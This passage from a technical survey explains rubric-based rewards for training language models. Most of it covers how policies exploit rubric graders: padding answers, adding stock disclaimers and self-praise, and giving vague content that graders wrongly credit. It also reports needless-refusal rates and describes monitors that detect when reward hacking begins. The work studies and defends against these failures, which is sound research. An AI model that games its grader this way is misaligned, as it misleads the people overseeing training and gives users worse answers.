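Implicit aggregation scored higher than explicit aggregation with both sets of rubrics on both tests. On HealthBench it led by 5.5 points with o3-mini's rubrics and by 2.2 with GPT-4o's. On the science questions it led by 5.3 and 6.3 points, respectively. The science model trained with explicit aggregation and GPT-4o's rubrics scored the same as the untrained model. The team concludes that a grader balances the criteria for a particular prompt better than fixed, hand-set weights do.

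That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from others. An overall mark can also reflect partial credit or faults that no criterion mentions, neither of which depends on weights. The science scores also varied between repeated evaluations, with standard deviations of 5.0 points for explicit aggregation and 4.1 for implicit aggregation when o3-mini wrote the rubrics, so the lead of 5.3 points could be partly noise. Rating against a reference answer, without a rubric, did about as well as the best rubric methods.

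General rubrics did worse than prompt-specific ones, but the size of the gap varied with the aggregation method. The general rubric in the table used explicit aggregation with equal weights. On HealthBench it trailed o3-mini's prompt-specific rubrics by only 0.9 points when both used explicit aggregation, so much of its distance from the best result came from the scoring method. In a separate experiment with implicit aggregation, the general rubric reached 29.0% and the prompt-specific ones 37.2%, which suggests that specific criteria help more when the grader can weigh them itself.

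The weights made little difference in that experiment. The score was 37.6% without them and 35.6% with only the essential criteria. The grader seems to have benefited from a fuller list of criteria, and could perhaps judge their relative importance without numbers. Weights could still matter in explicit aggregation, where a program has no other guide to importance.

Implicit aggregation, in which the grader gives each response one overall rating, needs fewer judgements than explicit aggregation but is harder to inspect. The medical rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, so explicit aggregation needed about 120 verdicts for the 16 responses to a prompt, while implicit aggregation needed 16 ratings. With explicit aggregation, a developer can look up which criterion lowered the reward. They can't tell from a rating of 7 out of 10 whether the grader took off marks for a missing warning or for an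 awkward style.

Weng and colleagues combined the approaches. Their reward is the average of three scores: a weighted sum of verdicts, the share of programmatic checks that the response passes, and a separate holistic score from a grader that doesn't use the prompt's rubric. They argue that judging criteria one by one can miss how the parts of a response fit together. For instance, an answer might recommend a phone plan and state every cost correctly, even though those costs make another plan the better choice.

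The reward is (s_r + s_c + α·s_g)/(2 + α), where s_r is the rubric score, s_c the score from programmatic checks, s_g the holistic mark and α its weight. When α is 1, a response that fails every programmatic check loses only a third of the possible reward, so breaking even a "hard" constraint doesn't reduce the reward to zero. The team reduced α steadily during training. Training Qwen3-4B this way raised its score from 14.7 to 22.0 on Arena-Hard and from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative writing test, though these gains come from the combination as a whole.

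### Weights fitted to a ranking

Choosing weights by hand becomes harder when a developer adds rule scores to an existing reward model, because the reward model may already favour the behaviour that a rule forbids. OpenAI faced this problem in 2024, when it wanted a chat model to refuse harmful requests politely and to answer harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted the weights to a target ranking instead:

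1. The team divided its policy on refusals into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language".
2. A grader answered yes or no to each proposition, and the system recorded the probability of "yes".
3. Written rules stated which combinations were ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. An ideal refusal apologised briefly, declined and didn't lecture the user.
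4. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of different quality. The rules determined how they should rank, so nobody had to label them by hand.
5. The team fitted a weight to each feature so that the total reward reproduced those rankings.

The total reward was R_tot = R_rm + sum of w_i·φ_i. Here R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is a feature such as the probability that proposition i is true, and w_i is its fitted weight. For each pair in which response a should rank above response b, the fitting procedure minimised

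max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a))

This quantity, called a hinge loss, is zero when a exceeds b by at least 1. Suppose the reward model scores a judgmental refusal 2.0 and a polite one 1.5, and the two differ only in the feature "judgmental", which is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The loss is then 1.5. A weight of −1.5 on that feature lowers the judgmental refusal's score to 0.5, which is 1 below the polite one's, so the loss falls to zero. If the reward model had scored the judgmental refusal even further above the polite one, the weight would be more negative. Sparrow's reward had no fitting step of this kind.

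With only 18 to 23 features for each type of response, the fitting took a few minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The team still needed people to label 518 responses to refine the grader's instructions.

Team members then compared the trained models without knowing which was which. The model trained with fitted rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and avoided needless refusals in 97.0%. A model trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7%, and one trained only for helpfulness scored 93.6% and 98.1%. The model trained with rules was therefore slightly less safe than the one trained on human labels, but it made far fewer needless refusals. The sample was small, with 70 requests that called for a plain refusal and 283 that called for an answer, and the evaluators knew the policy well.

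The method also depended on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, while the smallest got only 43.8% right. Needless refusals rose slightly when the team removed the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and used the rules alone, so the rules didn't fully replace the older reward model.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is a recent version of the idea that takes its target rankings from the model being trained. It starts from a rubric of 329 items, scores responses on those that matter in its experiments, and fits weights that predict how the model ranks those responses. The weights are readable, but they describe the model's existing preferences, whereas Mu's weights enforce a ranking that follows from rules people wrote. A developer who wants to change what a model values needs a target ranking based on written rules, or must edit the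 fitted weights afterwards.

### Ranking by comparison

In pairwise scoring, which K2's critic uses, the grader compares responses two at a time instead of scoring each one separately, and the results produce a ranking.

C should win all three of its comparisons in the phone example, because it has both merits and no fault. A's position depends on how heavily the critic penalises the compliment. If it treats the compliment as a minor fault, the order is C, A, B, D. If it treats the ban as absolute, A loses every comparison and the order becomes C, B, D, A. Both outcomes are consistent with the team's statement that K2 may weigh rubrics against its "internal priors".

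Training still needs numbers, and *Kimi K2* doesn't specify how the ranking becomes one. Purely as an illustration, let the reward be the share of comparisons that a response wins:

| Response | Compliment as a minor fault | Compliment as a veto |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.33 |

The mean is 0.5 in both columns. A is 0.17 above it in the first and 0.5 below it in the second. Even with the lenient critic, training now reinforces A more than it did with the weighted sum, which put A 0.05 above the mean. A ranking discards the distances between responses, so a narrow win over B counts as much as a wide one.

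That property helps when all the responses are good and yes-or-no verdicts would tie. But the critic may also have to choose between equally good answers, and with win shares, an arbitrary preference between them moves the reward as much as a preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. Allowing ties would reduce this problem. The K2 team may do so, but its account doesn't mention ties.

Comparing every pair also takes more compute as the group grows, since four responses make 6 pairs but 16 make 120. A critic's preferences may form a cycle, with A ranked above B, B above D and D above A, and the system then needs a rule to produce an order. A weighted sum can't produce such a cycle, since each response has one fixed total.

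### Kimi K2's training objective

Once each response has a reward, K2's training minimises the following quantity:

L(θ) = average over prompts x of (1/K) · sum over i of [ r(x, y_i) − r̄(x) − τ · log( π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) ) ]²

For each prompt x, the previous version of the policy, π_old, writes K responses, y_1 to y_K. The reward of response y_i is r(x, y_i), and r̄(x) is the mean reward of the K responses, as in GRPO. In the weighted-sum example, r(x, y_i) − r̄(x) is +0.05 for A and +0.25 for C.

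The new policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, and θ stands for its parameters. The ratio π_θ/π_old is the probability of the response under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The logarithm of this ratio is positive if the response has become more likely, negative if it has become less likely, and 0 if its probability is unchanged.

The constant τ is greater than zero and converts differences in reward into changes in probability. The bracket is zero when

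π_θ(y_i | x) = π_old(y_i | x) · exp( (r(x, y_i) − r̄(x)) / τ )

so the reward sets a target for each response. With τ at 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the target for C is 1.65 times its old probability and the target for A is 1.11 times. For B and D the factors are 0.90 and 0.61. If the praise rule is a veto, A's factor falls to 0.33. A smaller τ makes these changes larger: at 0.25, C's factor in the weighted-sum example would be 2.72.

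The square makes the loss grow whether the new probability is above or below the target. At the start of an update the logarithm is 0, so the push on each response is proportional to its reward minus the mean. The push weakens as the probability approaches the target and reverses if the probability passes it. The model usually can't match every target at once, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all its responses, so training reduces the average squared error.

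The term with τ works similarly to the KL penalty on drift. The policy that maximises average reward minus τ times the KL distance from π_old satisfies nearly the same equation, with a different constant in place of r̄(x). K2's reference is the policy that wrote the latest responses rather than an older frozen copy, so the term restrains each update but doesn't by itself limit the model's total drift over many updates.

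The scale of the rewards matters under this objective. Some versions of GRPO cancel any change of scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but K2's formula does not. Scoring the rankings from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1 would double every difference, and so double the gradient at the start of an update. K2 also learned from open-ended and checkable tasks in the same run, so the unstated conversion from ranks to rewards affects how strongly a preference about style influences the model compared with a correct solution in mathematics.

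For tasks such as creative writing, the team extended this procedure by sampling responses with more randomness early in training and less later. Varied responses give the critic more to choose between, but too much variety makes the finished model unreliable. The team also added a second loss, called a PTX loss, computed on hand-picked examples of good text, to keep the model from forgetting them during training on rewards.

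The team set a response length limit for each type of task, and the system cut off and penalised any response that exceeded it. *Kimi K2* credits this with making the model's answers more concise. The Clarity and Relevance rubric also rewards concise answers, so training encouraged brevity in at least two ways, only one of which came from a written principle.

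## How trained models exploit rubric-based rewards

A policy's rubric score can rise while its answers get no better, for two reasons. The grader may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet the criteria and still be a worse answer because the rubric leaves out something that matters. In the question about a baby's fever, a grader that accepts "keep an eye on her" as advice to seek urgent care has made a mistake. But a response that gives the right advice in the middle of four pages of loosely related facts may meet every criterion, and a grader that gives it full marks for doing so has applied the rubric correctly.

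A more accurate grader would catch "keep an eye on her", but would still pass the four pages unless someone added a criterion about length or relevance. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiments to measure grader errors and rubric gaps separately.

### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. To rate the graders, the team compared each one's verdicts on the untrained model's responses with the majority vote of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

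| Training grader | Agrees with panel, medicine | Agrees with panel, science | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

These figures are for responses from a model that hasn't yet been trained against the grader. Training reinforces responses that the grader mistakenly scores too high, so an error rate that seems tolerable at the start can grow.

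The panel also scored the policy's responses at regular checkpoints, but its scores did not affect training. This reference reward used the same prompts, rubrics and formula as the proxy reward, and counted a criterion as met only when all three panel models agreed that it was. Any difference between the two rewards therefore comes from the graders.

The team then asked how much of the credit that the policy had just gained was undeserved. They call this the exploitation rate:

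exploitation rate at checkpoint t = sum of w·N·J / sum of w·N

The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint t but didn't at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Suppose the policy gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models reject the criterion with weight 3, and two reject the one with weight 2. The rate is 3/10, because a split verdict doesn't count as a rejection.

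Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

In the medical run with the weak grader, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern, rising from 21.4% before training to 29.3% at step 200, then falling to 27.7% by step 450. By these scores, the model lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports a quarter. With the strong grader, scores reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak grader still improved the model on HealthBench, but by less than if it had stopped at step 200.

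Using a larger policy didn't reduce exploitation. When the team repeated the weak-grader medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models earned higher reference rewards, but a similar share of their new credit was undeserved.

The exploitation rate can also rise because the grader makes random errors. Such a grader will credit some unmet criteria at one checkpoint and not at the next. While the policy is improving quickly, these chance credits are a small share of the newly credited criteria, but once improvement stops they make up most of them. The rate alone therefore can't show whether the policy has learned to trigger errors. The steady rise in training reward is better evidence that it has, since chance credits don't accumulate.

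The amount of exploitation that remains under the strong grader is less certain. The team compared all the graders with medical experts' pass or fail labels, using a score on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80.2 and the weak one (GPT-4o-mini) scored 76.3. The strong grader therefore matched the experts as well as the panel models did, and some of the 15% to 28% may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The true rate could be higher or lower than reported. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they count only unanimous rejections, but the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts no better (80.5) than a single member's did. The contrast between weak and strong graders is more certain, although the team ran each configuration only once.

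### What graders wrongly credit

Across the four runs, the team collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader marked a criterion as met and the whole panel disagreed. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter, and the team grouped the descriptions into three types. The examples below illustrate these types using the fever question.

| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the response contains |
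|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Advises urgent care for a baby under three months and explains why" | The advice, but no explanation |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "States that a baby under three months needs urgent care" | "Very young babies need extra caution" |
| Matching the topic, not the claim | 29.4% | "Gives 38°C as the temperature at which to call a doctor" | A paragraph on how to take a temperature |

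In most of the compound errors (32.9% of all cases), the grader accepted a response that met only one of a criterion's two required parts. The instructions told the grader to answer "true" only if a response met every part, except for lists of examples introduced by phrases such as "for example". The most common mistake therefore broke an explicit instruction, so clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent it.

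The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. They may be right, but a single model wrote all the error descriptions, and the way it wrote them could make different mistakes look alike.

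Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the same weakness. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the edit, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the graders still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of those cases, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore reduced credit more than deleting general statements did, but much less than it should have. The figures may overstate how often graders overlook a deletion, because some of the original responses may never have contained the required content.

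A vague, cautious answer can earn credit without being helpful. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the response to ask where the patient lived. The response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

When the grader wrongly credits one response, it can also change what the policy learns from the others in the group. In the phone-plan example, response D stated the costs correctly but recommended no plan, and scored 0.5. Suppose D also says that one plan "is popular with light users", and the grader accepts this as a recommendation. D's reward rises to 1.0 and the group's mean rises from 0.75 to 0.875. D goes from 0.25 below the mean to 0.125 above it, so training now encourages it. Response A, which named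 a plan, goes from 0.05 above the mean to 0.075 below it, although its own reward hasn't changed.

Fan and Yoon also trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, on HealthBench with each of these two graders. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models declined. Mahmoud and colleagues, who used a different policy and panel, saw a less severe failure in which the reference reward rose at first.

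### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models check every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, compares the policy with itself when it can see the rubric:

1. The system puts the rubric in the policy's instructions, and the policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
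2. For each response, the system computes the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the rubric in view.
3. It computes the same quantity for the same response with the rubric removed.
4. The gap is the average of the second figure subtracted from the third.

In symbols,

Δ = average of [ ℓ(response | prompt) − ℓ(response | prompt and rubric) ]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote these responses with the rubric in view and finds them less likely without it. If ℓ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, which means that removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less probable. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

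Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak graders, the gap stopped closing partway through training, then levelled off or widened again. In every run, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the highest reference reward. The training reward did not indicate this peak, because it was highest at or near the last checkpoint even when the panel's scores had begun to fall.

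The measure depends on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric, and the team checked that it does. With the rubric, the untrained model earned a reference reward of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. Without it, the policies trained with the weak grader never exceeded 0.38 and 0.36. The untrained model could evidently meet most of the criteria if told what they were. Much of what it had to learn was what graders look for in an answer, and a model learning this can easily learn what a grader will accept instead.

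Stopping at the right moment gained little here. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13% of reference reward compared with the best checkpoint, while stopping by the training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap's target is also a set of answers written to the rubric, so if the rubric is faulty, the gap can keep closing while the policy's answers get worse.

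### Better rubric scores and worse answers

That seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong grader. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

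| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so careless grading can't explain the conflict. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the explanation in the rubrics, sorting 12,956 criteria by what the grader has to check. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by including something, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria met by avoiding something, such as false statements, made up 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

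During training, the policy went from satisfying 27.6% of presence-based criteria to 42.5%, while its share of absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. A single stock sentence can satisfy many of these criteria. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

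Rubrics contain few prohibitions because a person or model writing one can list the facts that a good answer contains, but not all the ways an answer can be misleading, tedious or wrong. As a result, according to the instructions for graders in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), every extra sentence might satisfy one more criterion, while breaking a prohibition loses few points. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests that rubric writers check for this fault by asking whether a poor answer could easily get full marks. One warning sign it lists is a rubric that gives most of its points for supplying more tips, citations or examples. Shan and Shao describe such exploitation as overfitting, in which the policy adapts to the quirks of one rubric rather than to the wider set of criteria that the rubric samples. Because the rubric also stays the same throughout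 training, a template that earns credit once will keep earning it, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each training step on a random part of the rubric.

The graders who worked "without the rubric" still had written instructions, which named five qualities and told them to pay special attention to factual errors. Under these instructions, a long list with several mistakes was to score lower than a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The instructions were in effect a general rubric that replaced the prompt-specific one, and their wording counted against the kind of answer that training had produced. This preference is sensible for medical advice, and many readers would share it. But no patients or doctors took part in the comparison, so the result is more direct evidence of a conflict between two written standards than of a loss of quality.

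The fall in correctness also depends on the rating scale. A rating of 5 allowed one or two minor errors, 3 meant three or four incorrect claims, and 1 meant five or more. An answer nearly three times as long will therefore usually lose marks even if the proportion of false claims stays the same. For a given prompt, answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria made more claims in total (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect showed almost no relationship (−0.01). This suggests that the model made more mistakes mainly because it said more. Those mistakes are no less harmful to a patient who acts on them, but stopping the padding would do more to prevent them than improving the model's medical knowledge.

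A stronger grader reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively. Even in that last case, where the rating fell least, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

On HealthBench prompts, the medical model from the strong-grader run lost only 0.24 points overall, perhaps because it padded its answers less. Its answers grew by a factor of 1.7 on HealthBench and by almost 3 on the team's own prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That explanation is less likely, because the policy never trained on those rubrics, and the graders who rated the answers without a rubric never saw them.

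This evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledges. The rubrics favour inclusion and the answers grew longer, but the team did not train the same policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether the padding would stop. K2's Clarity and Relevance rubric covers the fault that these prompt-specific rubrics missed, because it rewards leaving out unnecessary detail.

### One known bias at a time

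Outside the laboratory, a grader may favour length, flattery and confident claims all at once, which makes it hard to trace a policy's bad habits to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by building a bias into the reward deliberately. In their test environment, called CHERRL, the reward is

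biased reward = clean reward + α·b

The clean reward is an ordinary rubric score between 0 and 1 from a language model. A second grader sets b to 1 if it finds one chosen feature in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The main experiments set α to 0.5, so the feature is worth half the clean reward's range. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both graders were Qwen3.5-27B.

The team tried four features: particular words or phrases, a warm closing remark, a rigid layout and praise of the response itself. They trained a separate policy for each feature on each of two datasets, VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It didn't discover the warm closing on VerInstruct or the rigid layout on HealthBench, probably because responses with those features are rare on those tasks.

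The "clean" reward is a score with no added bonus, but it still comes from a language model with its own biases. Two team members graded a sample of responses from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean reward by 0.095 on average.

The team defined the start of reward hacking as the first step at which two signals both passed their thresholds. The signals were the average difference between biased and clean reward, and the frequency of the feature among the highest-scoring responses. Because the starting step depends on the thresholds, they tried 12 combinations and reported the most common step and the range.

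| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |

The difference between the two rewards is 0.5 times the share of responses that receive the bonus, so the thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to a feature that appears in 16% to 24% of responses. An onset in the table marks when the trick became common, and the answers may have started to get worse earlier or later.

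### Which flaw a policy exploits first

Wang and colleagues explain the differences in timing with the odds ratio in the table. This is the odds of a feature appearing in a successful response divided by its odds in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps, where success means a clean reward above 0.5. If 20% of successful responses and 32% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53. A ratio below 1 means that the feature tends to accompany failure, so ordinary training discourages it and the policy takes longer to discover that it earns reward.

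Within each dataset, the order fits this account perfectly, but there are only three biases in each. The team reports that the relationship also holds when α is 0.3 or 1.0, but the published figures for those settings cover only the layout bias on VerInstruct and the word bias on HealthBench. At both settings, the layout bias had the higher odds ratio but took hold much later, contrary to the account's prediction. These results don't refute the account, because the datasets differ, but they give it little support.

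How often the policy produces a feature at all may matter more. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using graders that check answers to mathematics problems. One grader accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of problems. For each trick, they measured before training how often the policy produces it and how often the grader accepts it, then multiplied the two rates. The product, which they call exposure, is the rate at which the policy will collect undeserved rewards at the start of training.

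The policy exploited the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time starting with the trick that had the highest exposure. The grader's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first trick in 6 of those runs, and how often the policy produced each trick correctly predicted it in only 2. In one follow-up experiment, the grader accepted one trick 61% of the time and another 90% of the time, but the policy produced the less accepted trick several times as often and exploited it first. Exposure didn't predict which tricks the policy exploited later. Once a trick fills most of the responses, another can overtake it if the grader accepts it more often and the policy still produces it occasionally.

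A grader's average accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. The grader that accepted the brace was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it came from was right on only 93.3%, and a policy exploited it in one of three runs. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a more accurate grader was safer, but their two graders differed in many ways. A developer choosing between graders would need to know how each handles the exploits a policy is likely to find.

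Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the tricks first, because only 19 of 174,760 natural responses contained one. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded response in its group and is therefore strongly reinforced. Rubric grading gives partial credit, which should weaken this effect, and the tricks that fool it, such as a vague sentence on the right topic, are much more common in ordinary writing than a lone brace. These differences suggest that policies would find the flaws of rubric graders more easily but exploit them more gradually, though these experiments didn't test that.

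A bias towards particular words also appeared in ChatGPT, where OpenAI found that a reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the reward scored such answers higher than others to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed that reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. By then it had already begun to train GPT-5.5, which had the same bias. The reward may or may not have come from a written rubric, but nobody had meant it to favour goblins, and OpenAI found the cause only after the words had spread.

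### Finding the start of an exploit in training records

A slight increase in reassuring closing remarks is harder to notice than goblins. Wang and colleagues built a software agent that searches a training run for the start of reward hacking. It has access to the prompts, responses, overall scores and rubrics, but not to the clean reward or to any description of the bias. It compares early and late responses, generates a guess about what has changed, and measures how common the change is at different steps to narrow down when it spread.

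The best version of the monitor found a start date in all six exploited runs, and its dates differed from the reference dates by a total of 120 steps. The layout bias accounted for 82 of those steps because it spread slowly and had no sharp beginning. The monitor dated the start of self-praise to step 482 on VerInstruct and step 454 on HealthBench, both within six steps of the reference. A simpler monitor, which judged samples from 16 fixed steps one at a time and could see the policy's reasoning, missed all three HealthBench runs. Showing it the scores as well didn't help. A single response that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the pattern is visible only when compared with responses from earlier in training.

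Comparing only the beginning and end of training isn't enough either. In a trial with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct word-bias run. It recognised the exploit but dated it to step 631, more than 500 steps too late. A developer who relied on that date would discard too little of the training run.

### Self-praise

Kimi K2's Explicit Justification rule forbids self-praise. In CHERRL, this was typically a closing remark that the response had followed the instructions or met the user's needs. It took hold more slowly than the other exploited features on both datasets, and it did the most damage. The table gives each policy's score on a test close to its training task, IFBench for the policies trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench for the others.

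| Policy | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean reward only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for layout | 27.3 | (not exploited) |
| Bonus for warm closing | (not exploited) | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Clean training raised the HealthBench score by 4.6 points. When the reward included a bonus for particular words or a warm closing, the score still rose, but by less. When the bonus was for self-praise, the reward rose during training but the HealthBench score fell to 36.1, which is 6.7 points below the model before training and 11.3 below the clean policy.

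All the features earned the same bonus of 0.5, so its size can't explain why self-praise was worse than the others. The odds ratios show that, early in training, self-praise was more common in responses that failed the task, which may be the reason. When the bonus lifts one of these responses above the group's average, training reinforces its poor content as well as the self-praise. For example, a response with a clean reward of 0.4 scores 0.9 if it ends with a boast, which beats a better response with a clean reward of 0.8 and no boast.

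If this is the reason, longer training could recover some of the lost quality. Once nearly every response contains self-praise, their scores differ only in the clean reward. The self-praise would remain, however, because responses without it would always score lower.

A developer who evaluates a policy only by another language model's preferences could mistake self-praise for improvement. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the VerInstruct policy trained to praise itself scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the clean policy and 10.3 for the original model. Wang and colleagues suggest that such habits may appeal to the judge model. The effect isn't consistent, since the HealthBench policy trained to praise itself scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard, against 10.6 for the clean one.

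A bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than any real grader's bias toward self-praise. A smaller bias tends to delay an exploit, but it didn't prevent one in the team's tests. When they reduced α from 0.5 to 0.3 for the word bias on HealthBench, the exploit began at step 133 instead of step 91. They didn't publish the same test for self-praise. A ranking method such as K2's could also magnify a weak bias, since telling the critic that the answer is thorough may be enough to decide a close comparison.

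## Criteria written to forbid known exploits

In CHERRL, self-praise raised the reward because the researchers had attached a bonus to it. Other graders may favour it without anyone having planned that, and a developer who notices the policy boasting has to cancel the advantage somehow. The most direct way is to write a criterion that forbids the boast. The work goes in a loop:

1. Collect responses that scored well.
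2. Look for a feature they share that makes them worse for the reader.
3. Describe the feature so that a grader can recognise it in a single response.
4. Add the description to the reward, so that responses with the feature score less.
5. Resume training, then inspect the high-scoring responses again.

People can do all of this by hand. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead had language models run the loop during training.

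### Penalties that a model writes during training

Dynalize adds written penalties to a preference reward model, which has no written criteria of its own. The team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on each of two tasks: replying to a patient as a counsellor and writing a short story.

Every five steps, a large model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and whether each was above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for faults in the above-average responses, because training already discourages the others. The system accepts a proposed penalty only if the fault appears under at least two prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller grader then checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

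r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · (number of penalties that apply to y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. In a reward model of this kind, a lead of 0.5 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 62% of the time, so one penalty cancels a modest preference. One of the counselling penalties begins "The reply asks two or more distinct questions in a single turn". Another covers replies that offer the patient a menu of options. A reply that does both loses a full point.

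The team scored the counsellor on MindEval, where one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. A language model also scored the stories from 0 to 100. "End" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

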